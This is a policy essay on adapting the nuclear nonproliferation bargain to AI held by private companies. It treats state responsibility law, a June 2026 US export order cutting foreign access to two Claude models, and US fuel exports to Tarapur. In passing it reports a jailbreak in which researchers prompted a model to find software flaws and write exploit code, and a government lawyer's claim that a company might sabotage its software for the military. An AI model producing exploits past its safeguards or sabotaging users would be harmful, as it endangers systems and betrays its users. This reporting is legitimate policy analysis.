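# Adapting the nuclear nonproliferation bargain to AI held by private companies

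## What the NPT promised, and who would have to keep such promises for AI

In the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most states gave up the option of nuclear weapons, while the few that already had them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and hold disarmament talks. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). People who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often take it as a model. In an AI version, a recipient state would accept limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). It might agree not to train such models, or to let inspectors into its data centres. In return, it would get access to the models, computing power or money.

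The governments that led the 1968 bargain ran their own weapons programmes. Frontier AI is different because companies develop and own the models, decide who may use them and set the prices. A government that offered a similar bargain for AI would therefore be promising things that companies would have to do. This matters more for some promises than for others, and the NPT already contained some that governments could not keep alone.

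### The bargain in the treaty text

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five articles contain the main exchange between the two groups, and they differ in how far a government can keep them through its own actions.

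| Article | What the parties undertake | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states do not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them | Mainly the government, which holds the weapons |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states do not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | The government |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material; every party exports nuclear goods to them only under safeguards | Governments, plant operators and exporters |
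| IV | All parties facilitate the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to do so contribute to its development elsewhere | Largely reactor builders, fuel suppliers and laboratories |
| VI | All parties negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The government |

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III was plainly written with private business in mind. Its safeguards extend to peaceful nuclear activity anywhere on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control abroad. They cover a privately owned power station as well as a state laboratory, so the government needs a law that makes the owner keep records and admit inspectors. The article's export rule binds every party, whether or not it has nuclear weapons,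 and the exported goods often belong to a company too.

The treaty's promised benefits are in Article IV, which is loosely worded. The parties "undertake to facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those "in a position to do so" must also contribute to nuclear energy in other countries, with due consideration for developing areas. The article specifies no quantity, date or supplier. A government can facilitate a sale by permitting it, but the buyer may still get no reactor if the manufacturer considers the buyer a poor credit risk.

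The NPT mentions price once, in Article V, which concerns nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Non-nuclear-weapon states were to get these at a charge "as low as possible", with nothing added for research and development. The explosive devices would have come from the nuclear-weapon states' weapons programmes, so the promise covered a product that governments already controlled. The service never came into use. A similar clause for AI would be much more burdensome, because research and training make up a large part of what a frontier model costs, and the company would lose income if the price excluded them.

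Government control has not made Article VI a success. The 2026 conference to review the treaty ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blamed the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious talk about disarmament. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the negotiators had dropped from their draft a direct call on the two countries to begin talks on a successor. An AI bargain could also fail because governments lacked the will to keep their promises, as well as because they lacked the control to do so.

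The treaty text was also only part of the bargain. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, a grant-maker in nuclear security, compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, more signal than barrier. He attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states, nine today, to a combination of security guarantees, export rules, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb. A state that wanted the protection of NATO or the Soviet Union had to forgo nuclear weapons of its own. Here too, governments were offering something they owned, their armed forces, whereas private companies own the AI models to which access would be promised.

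### Four promises and three forms of benefit

"Sharing AI" runs together four promises, and a government may be able to keep one of them and not the next.

- **Conduct** is what the companies do and refrain from doing: whether they test a model before release, turn away certain customers, report accidents or admit inspectors.
- **Access** is who may use the models or the chips, and for what.
- **Price** is what the users pay.
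- **Benefit delivery** is whether the promised thing arrives and keeps arriving. A rural clinic may have every right to use a medical model, at a price it can afford, and no reliable connection to run it over.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what a recipient state could receive into resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. Resources are the inputs to AI development: computing power, data, skilled people and information about how developers train their models. Companies hold most of these. A government that restricts chip exports can lift the restriction, but it cannot supply the chips itself.

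Access to systems may come through finished applications, through an application programming interface (API, which lets other software use a model), or through open-source models that anyone can download. Some of these are much more secure for the recipient than others. The company can suspend an API at any time. A downloaded model stays with whoever has it, though it becomes outdated, and nobody can take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues list the spread of dangerous capabilities among their main objections to benefit sharing.

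Financial proceeds might be a portion of company profits or of tax revenue. Tax revenue is the only benefit in the scheme that a home state could hand over by itself, since the companies would only have to pay their taxes. Sharing profits or equity would require either the companies' consent or a law compelling it.

Dennis and colleagues also raise the possibility that benefit sharing is redundant, because markets may spread AI widely without it. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1 were already available in most countries when they wrote. If markets do spread AI widely, a promise of access at the market price gives a recipient state little that it lacks. To be valuable, the promise would have to include a lower price, priority when computing power is short, or an assurance that the supply will not stop, all of which are harder for a government to promise on a company's behalf.

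Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say who must meet that claim, since the drafters of human rights law had mainly states in mind. In two of their examples, access to an invention depended on private owners, who were not carrying out a government's promise to other countries. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other manufacturers use the design without royalties.

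### The companies and their home states

A company's home state is the state whose law governs it because it is incorporated or based there. In late 2026, the main frontier companies are either American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi). The Chinese companies generally publish their models for download, while the leading American companies mostly sell access. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues also named the United States and China as the main frontier AI states, and added that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing frontier capabilities too.

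The United States and China would have to make most of the promises, each on behalf of several competing companies, but other governments would be involved too. Britain has some legal authority over the work of Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but has an American parent company. A promise to provide computing power would also involve chip manufacturers, and therefore Taiwan.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

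A home state might promise model access that the company then does not provide. Whether the state has broken its promise depends first on attribution, meaning whether the company's conduct legally counts as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. By default, the conduct of private persons, including companies incorporated in the state, is not attributable to the state.

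Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, from the legislature down to local authorities. If an export office refuses a permit for a promised shipment of chips, the refusal is the state's act, and the state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse.

Article 5 extends state responsibility to bodies that are not state organs but exercise governmental authority under the state's law. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, where the state is responsible for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. On this reasoning, the state is not responsible when an AI company sells model access abroad, because that is also a commercial activity.

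Article 8 covers private conduct on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The state must have directed or controlled the specific operation in which the wrong occurred. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contra rebels, the International Court of Justice found that heavy American subsidies did not make everything the contras did American conduct. Government contracts and cheap electricity for a data centre would fall far short of such control. State ownership is not enough by itself either, so a recipient could not hold a state responsible for an AI company's conduct merely because the government owned a stake in it. The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers, or the state uses its ownership or control to bring about the particular result.

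States can agree to stricter obligations. The Commission makes an exception for a "specific undertaking or guarantee", by which a state accepts responsibility for conduct that the ordinary rules would attribute only to a private party. A home state could guarantee in a treaty that its companies will supply a stated amount of computing power. If they supplied less, the state would be in breach, however hard it had tried to prevent the shortfall. Article IV of the NPT contains no comparable guarantee.

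Without a guarantee, the state's remaining duty is due diligence, which requires serious efforts to control private conduct but not a guaranteed result. The Commission gives the example that a host state is not responsible for the actions of private individuals who seize an embassy, but is responsible for its own failure to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. Under an older formula, from a commission of jurists in the 1920s, a state's responsibility depends on whether it neglected reasonable measures to prevent a crime and to pursue those who committed it.

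A 1983 shipment of heavy water shows how much can get past the NPT's export controls. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and about twenty tons of it in such a reactor can yield enough plutonium for one bomb a year, according to the 1988 *Testimony* to the West German parliament by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group. As NPT members, Norway and West Germany had promised not to supply heavy water to a non-nuclear-weapon state without inspection. The German trader Alfred Hempel's companies applied to export 15 tons from Norway and gave the producer, Norsk Hydro, a German government certificate stating that the water would enter West Germany.

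Norsk Hydro's shipment went to India, which had not joined the treaty. The aircraft landed in Basel, took on 6.6 tons of Soviet heavy water and left for Bombay the same day, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (2017). Norsk Hydro insisted that it learned of the diversion only from the press in April 1988. That November, a Norwegian prosecutor confirmed the destination to reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

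Under the Commission's rules, the diversion was the act of Hempel's company, not of West Germany. The company was not an organ of the state and exercised no public authority, and nothing suggests that officials told it to send the heavy water to Bombay. A due diligence claim against West Germany would rest on its refusal to look into the diversion afterwards. Norway and Switzerland publicly asked it to investigate, but it refused even to ask the company where the heavy water had gone, the Wisconsin Project reported at the time. Such a claim would not have brought the water back. Norway announced in 1992 that it had no legal means to make India return it, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*.

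Some lawyers think states already owe a duty of this kind over AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) derive it from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against grave harm. They admit that the principle's exact legal contours remain in dispute. Even if they are right, the duty would oblige a home state to regulate dangerous development but would not entitle a recipient state to a model or to a particular price.

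### Ways to bind a company

Home-state law is the most familiar route. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier states drew up common lists and guidelines for nuclear exports and then, as Robichaud describes, wrote them into domestic law. Such export controls require a company to get government permission before it supplies goods, technology or access to foreigners. These laws often come only after the scandal they should have prevented. Reunified Germany tightened its licensing rules and criminal law only in the early 1990s, after scandals that included a poison gas factory in Libya, according to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). Another weakness, for recipients, is that the company owes its duty to its own government, which may decline to enforce the law or may repeal it.

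A home state could require an operating licence for frontier AI development, on condition that the company sets aside some of its computing capacity for recipient states. The harshest penalty for breaking that condition would be to withdraw the licence, but the company could then supply nobody. The state would therefore have to rely mostly on fines or smaller restrictions.

A direct obligation is a duty that an international instrument or contract places on the company itself. Treaties ordinarily bind the states that join them, so a treaty that imposes duties on a company also needs a body with the power to act against that company. A company can instead sign a contract with an international body. The contract can set quantities, prices and deadlines, which Article IV leaves out, and that body can enforce its terms. But a contract binds only the companies that choose to sign, and they will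 want something in return. A hybrid instrument is a single arrangement in which both states and companies take on commitments.

### Whether governments can simply give the order

A critic could reply that this argument overstates the importance of private ownership, because governments can command their companies when they choose to. In June 2026 a US export order cut off foreign users of two of Anthropic's Claude models. A legislature can tax a company, license it, requisition its output or, as a last resort, nationalise it. The nuclear trade also had private suppliers, one of which fuelled India's Tarapur power station, and the NPT has lasted more than half a century. On this view, whether a promise is kept depends mainly on whether the home state wants to keep it, now as in 1968, and the record of Article VI suggests that owning the technology helps very little when the state does not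 want to.

This is largely right for conduct. An order to stop doing something is simple to state, and officials can usually find out whether the company has obeyed. The same is true of access, insofar as access means permission. An order to supply a model at a low price for twenty years is harder to enforce. Supply takes staff, chips, maintenance and new versions of the model, and a reluctant company can do the job badly in many ways without disobeying the order. A government can cover the difference in price from its own budget, but then it is promising public money that its parliament has to approve every year.

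The words "when they choose to" also matter, because a government may have authority over a company and not use it. West Germany had ample authority over Hempel's company but would not question it. A recipient state cannot make another government use its powers, and it has some reason to fear those powers, because a government that can order a company to supply the recipient can also order it to stop. Dennis and colleagues count coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing for this reason.

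Article 8 gives the home state its own reason not to order particular deliveries. If it instructs a company to make them, the company's conduct in carrying out those instructions may count as the state's, and a botched delivery could become a dispute between governments. A careful legal adviser would tell the minister to keep the NPT's wording and promise to "facilitate".

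## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign users of two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic made commitments whose exact terms neither side disclosed.

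The United States had not promised anyone access to these models, so it didn't break a bargain. But a recipient state under an AI version of the NPT would depend on the same companies, department and export laws.

### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company offered it only to selected partners in a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 9 June as the release date of both models, although the legal site Mondaq (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April. The partners received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models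 over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also distinguishes Mythos Preview from the June release.

On 2 June, a week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic had already cooperated in this way. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

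At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company's older models stayed available.

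Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials separately told Anthropic that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and the company argued that recalling models on such thin grounds would halt every developer's releases if the standard were applied generally. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku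 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If those results are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from them. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

The government said much less about its reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, handled such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company repaired them and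 considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the jailbreak alone hardly explains a worldwide cut-off.

Officials may have been more worried about who already had Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described American concern that some partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, were too closely linked to China. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions another report, based on a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

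After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return on 26 June to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Although the licence requirement had gone, Anthropic was then still coordinating with the government over when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, would get Mythos 5 back.

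### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if the company did not keep these commitments.

Anthropic said it had trained a smaller AI system to screen requests, and that this new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also rejects more harmless coding requests, so the settlement left customers everywhere with a slightly worse product. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised government testers early access and help from its technical staff. It also promised to share information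 about serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

These terms all concern conduct, except for the early access and the computing power, which go to the home state. Foreign customers and governments were not parties to the settlement and gained no rights from it. Spencer Fane notes that the June letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers no notice, hearing or appeal if Lutnick reimposes them.

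### A private letter with worldwide effect

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need those departments' formal approval and that this one had no interagency review.

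The letter rested on two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which an export control expert told Reuters the Commerce Department had never used before. The second was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in every country. It is hard to see how the military intelligence rule would cover a Canadian legal assistant, for example.

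Whether Anthropic was exporting anything is also in dispute. American AI companies typically run their models on servers inside the United States, so a user abroad can send a prompt and receive an answer without the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) leaving the country. For foreigners already in the United States, the government relies on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as sending it to that person's home country. The government therefore has to argue that letting someone question a model amounts to releasing it.

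Existing rules mostly weigh against treating remote access to a model as an export. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the bureau's website. When the firm wrote at the end of June, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access and for which there would be little need if BIS already had that authority.

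The government could argue that enough access to a model eventually gives away much of what its weights contain. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice developers call distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That might work for some answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. The government has a much stronger case when it comes to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

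The Biden administration had tried a narrower control. Its January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The rule covered sending copies of a model abroad, which fits export law far better than letting foreigners use a model through a chat window. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

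Based on the legal texts as they stood in June, Anthropic would probably have had the stronger case in court, but it did not sue. It had recently filed confidentially for an initial public offering, it faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed the order, and a negotiated settlement was likely to be quicker than a judgment. A government with doubtful legal authority may therefore get its way as long as the company prefers to settle.

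### The customer that did sue

Legion LegalTech is a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has staff in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and it also invoked a federal law that protects the free flow of informational materials across borders. Legion told the court that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, TechSpot reported.

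The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the immediate harm and may leave the court with little to decide. Legion's contract did not keep the service running. The supplier was willing to provide it and had the capacity, but its government had forbidden it to. The same could happen to a recipient state that bought access by contract, or to buyers of any product if the supplier's government halts exports, as India did with vaccines in 2021.

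A treaty promise of access would at least give the recipient state a clear legal claim if the Commerce Department refused access, because the department is a state organ and its refusal would count as an act of the United States. But the United States would surely insist on a national security exception and would want to decide for itself when the exception applied.

### What the allies asked for

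Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026). The G7 leaders then met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset", and that Washington was starting an era of using its AI as a weapon against allies.

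G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Macron of France led the talks. He also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported. He had good reason to talk to the companies as well as Trump, because only the companies could provide the service if Trump lifted the ban.

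At the end of the summit, the leaders issued a joint statement promising closer coordination on AI and asking officials to study its effects on financial stability and jobs. The access scheme was still under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Nine days later, Lutnick issued his first list of trusted partners, and the institutions on it were American. The allies got Fable 5 back on 1 July with everyone else. Accounts of the settlement describe a bargain over safeguards between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and nothing in them suggests that diplomatic pressure brought the date forward.

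The allies could have made a more modest request. They could have asked the United States to promise to give notice before it cuts off a friendly country, explain its reasons, allow time to move hospitals or banks to another model, and hear an appeal. The government could keep this promise by itself, because no company would have to deliver anything. It could still act against a real threat, but it would want an exception for emergencies, and officials might well have called 12 June an emergency.

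### GPT-5.6 and the approved lists

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, but issued no export order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Some observers had suspected that the administration singled Anthropic out because of an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI weakens that suspicion a little, though the government had gone further with Anthropic by threatening prosecution.

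In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Glasswing list and the partner list for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, both needed official approval. The White House responded that participation was "voluntary".

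The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The scheme in the 2 June order is voluntary on paper and lets companies and officials choose early users together. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next laboratory come forward, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that comes forward after hearing this is not acting entirely voluntarily. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, had already concluded in June that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier AI and did not want to admit it.

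This is an odd licensing regime because its criteria are private and its main penalty is an export order of doubtful legality. A conventional operating licence has published conditions, and the holder can usually challenge its withdrawal. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation meant more national security. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

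A recipient state may therefore need approval from both the company and the US government to get access, and it may never see the criteria that either uses.

### The company that refused its own government

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out several months before the export order because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. They told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

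The government's lawyer argued that Anthropic might go beyond objecting and tamper with its software so that it failed the military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. That fear was hard to reconcile with the military's continued use of Claude, including to choose targets in Iran.

Anthropic went to court this time. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March (Associated Press, *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon's 'Orwellian notion'*, 2026). On 27 August she struck down the designation, calling the government's record of its reasons "slim" and ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government was expected to contest the ruling (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal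 and baseless'*, 2026).

So Anthropic obeyed within hours when it was ordered to stop supplying, but for six months it resisted a demand to supply on terms it disliked. However, Judge Lin ruled only on whether the government could punish the company for its criticism, not on whether it could compel the company to provide a model. A statute written to compel companies to do so might survive in court. Companies also fear some penalties more than others, and Anthropic could do without Pentagon contracts more easily than without its foreign customers.

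Even so, the dispute suggests that a government may be unable to keep a promise of access to a private company's model. If Anthropic can resist its own defence department over how a customer uses Claude, it can also resist a foreign ministry that Washington has promised to supply. A recipient state might want a model for police or border work that the company's terms of use forbid. The home state would then have to persuade the company, pass a law or break its promise. It would be wiser for the home state to agree the permitted uses with the company before signing anything.

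Relations had improved by September, when Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). That remark could give a recipient state little reassurance, since the company's standing with the minister who controlled its exports had reversed twice in a year for reasons unrelated to the recipient.

### Offering AI abroad without promising it

The administration also wants American AI to spread. An executive order Trump signed in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign markets. Each package must include chips and other data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal help they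 want. The government gives the packages it selects priority for support such as loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

The programme promotes exports. Companies choose whether to apply, and applicants write their own offers. The order sets no quantity, price or length of service, and it gives the receiving country no right to a package. A company's obligations to its customer come from the contract between them. The packages must also comply with American export controls, so a letter like the one of 12 June could interrupt a package that the same department had chosen to support.

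Government finance can subsidize a package for the buyer, particularly where commercial banks would charge a poor country high interest, but the company still sets its price. The published accounts of the June letters do not mention price. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, Anthropic alone set the terms. Most paying subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to buy usage credits.

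## Nuclear fuel for Tarapur: a private supplier under its home state's export law

Companies already handled much of the peaceful nuclear trade when the NPT entered into force. General Electric built India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur near Bombay, and a private Washington firm, Edlow International, later applied for the licences to ship fuel there. In Europe, Urenco grew out of a joint British, Dutch and West German programme to enrich uranium. By 2013, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), it had nearly 30 per cent of the world market and belonged to the British and Dutch governments and two private German utilities.

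The United States requires its companies to get permission to export nuclear goods, and it usually avoids promising delivery to foreign buyers. It did promise to deliver fuel for Tarapur, but a law that Congress passed 15 years later interfered with the deliveries.

### Permission to export

Before an American company can export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel, the US government needs an agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, explain that these agreements authorise trade but "do not guarantee that cooperation will take place". The buyer's government makes much firmer commitments: it must keep international safeguards on whatever it receives, use none of it for explosives or other military purposes, and get American consent before enriching the material or extracting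 plutonium from used fuel. If the buyer's government explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand the material and equipment back.

The exporter then needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal regulator that applies criteria Congress wrote into the Act. If the NRC cannot find that an export meets them, the President may still authorise it on national security or non-proliferation grounds, but Congress has 60 days of session to object. A reactor builder may therefore be unable to ship even with a section 123 agreement in place and a signed contract.

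The Energy Department regulates transfers of nuclear know-how under rules called Part 810. These cover training, advice and working knowledge as well as blueprints and computer code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019). An engineer may need authorisation to teach a foreign customer even if no equipment leaves the United States. The Energy Secretary permits some work in advance for a list of approved countries and decides other cases individually, with the State Department's agreement. Part 810 transfers do not require a section 123 agreement, and Congress does not review them. In 2019, Secretary Rick Perry told Congress that he had approved some for Saudi Arabia. The department withheld information about seven of them because the companies considered it commercially confidential.

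Access to an AI model is more like this kind of know-how than like a shipment of fuel. The nuclear rules expressly cover teaching and advice, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to stretch more general export rules to stop foreigners from using Claude.

### What the United States promised in 1963

The agreement on Tarapur, which appears in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), dates from August 1963 and was to last 30 years. The United States promised that its Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear energy, "will sell" India all the enriched uranium the station needed. The limit was 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A separate contract was to settle the delivery schedule. India agreed to fuel the station only with this uranium and with material produced in the station itself. The American promise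 was much firmer than the one in Article IV of the NPT, because it specified the goods, the seller and a maximum quantity.

The United States promised only to "permit" American suppliers to export equipment, "subject to applicable laws, regulations and license requirements". The fuel clause contains no such reservation, probably because the government itself produced enriched uranium, while reactors and spare parts belonged to General Electric and other companies.

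India accepted safeguards at Tarapur and guaranteed that nothing it received under the agreement would go into weapons. A further agreement between India, the United States and the IAEA brought the agency into the inspections in 1971. But India stayed out of the NPT, and several of its other nuclear facilities remained closed to inspectors.

### A new condition

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor, not from Tarapur, but the test persuaded Congress that inspecting individual plants was not enough. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a non-nuclear-weapon state could buy American reactors and fuel only if it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities (full-scope safeguards). Existing customers had two years to comply. India refused. The 1963 agreement contained no such condition. The act restricted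 exports, but it was also meant to make the United States a more reliable supplier, according to the bill summary in Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 665* (1978).

Edlow, as India's agent, had applied to ship about 40 tons of uranium in two consignments, along with spare parts. The State Department supported the applications, arguing that they fell within the two-year grace period because Edlow had filed them before September 1979 and had reasonably expected the first deliveries before the deadline of 10 March 1980. The commissioners rejected this argument by four votes to none. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), they wrote that Congress had wanted the condition to fall like a "guillotine" on a fixed date. Under the department's reading, an application could escape the condition for years just because officials were slow to comment on it, and the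 department had taken nearly nine months to comment on Edlow's second application.

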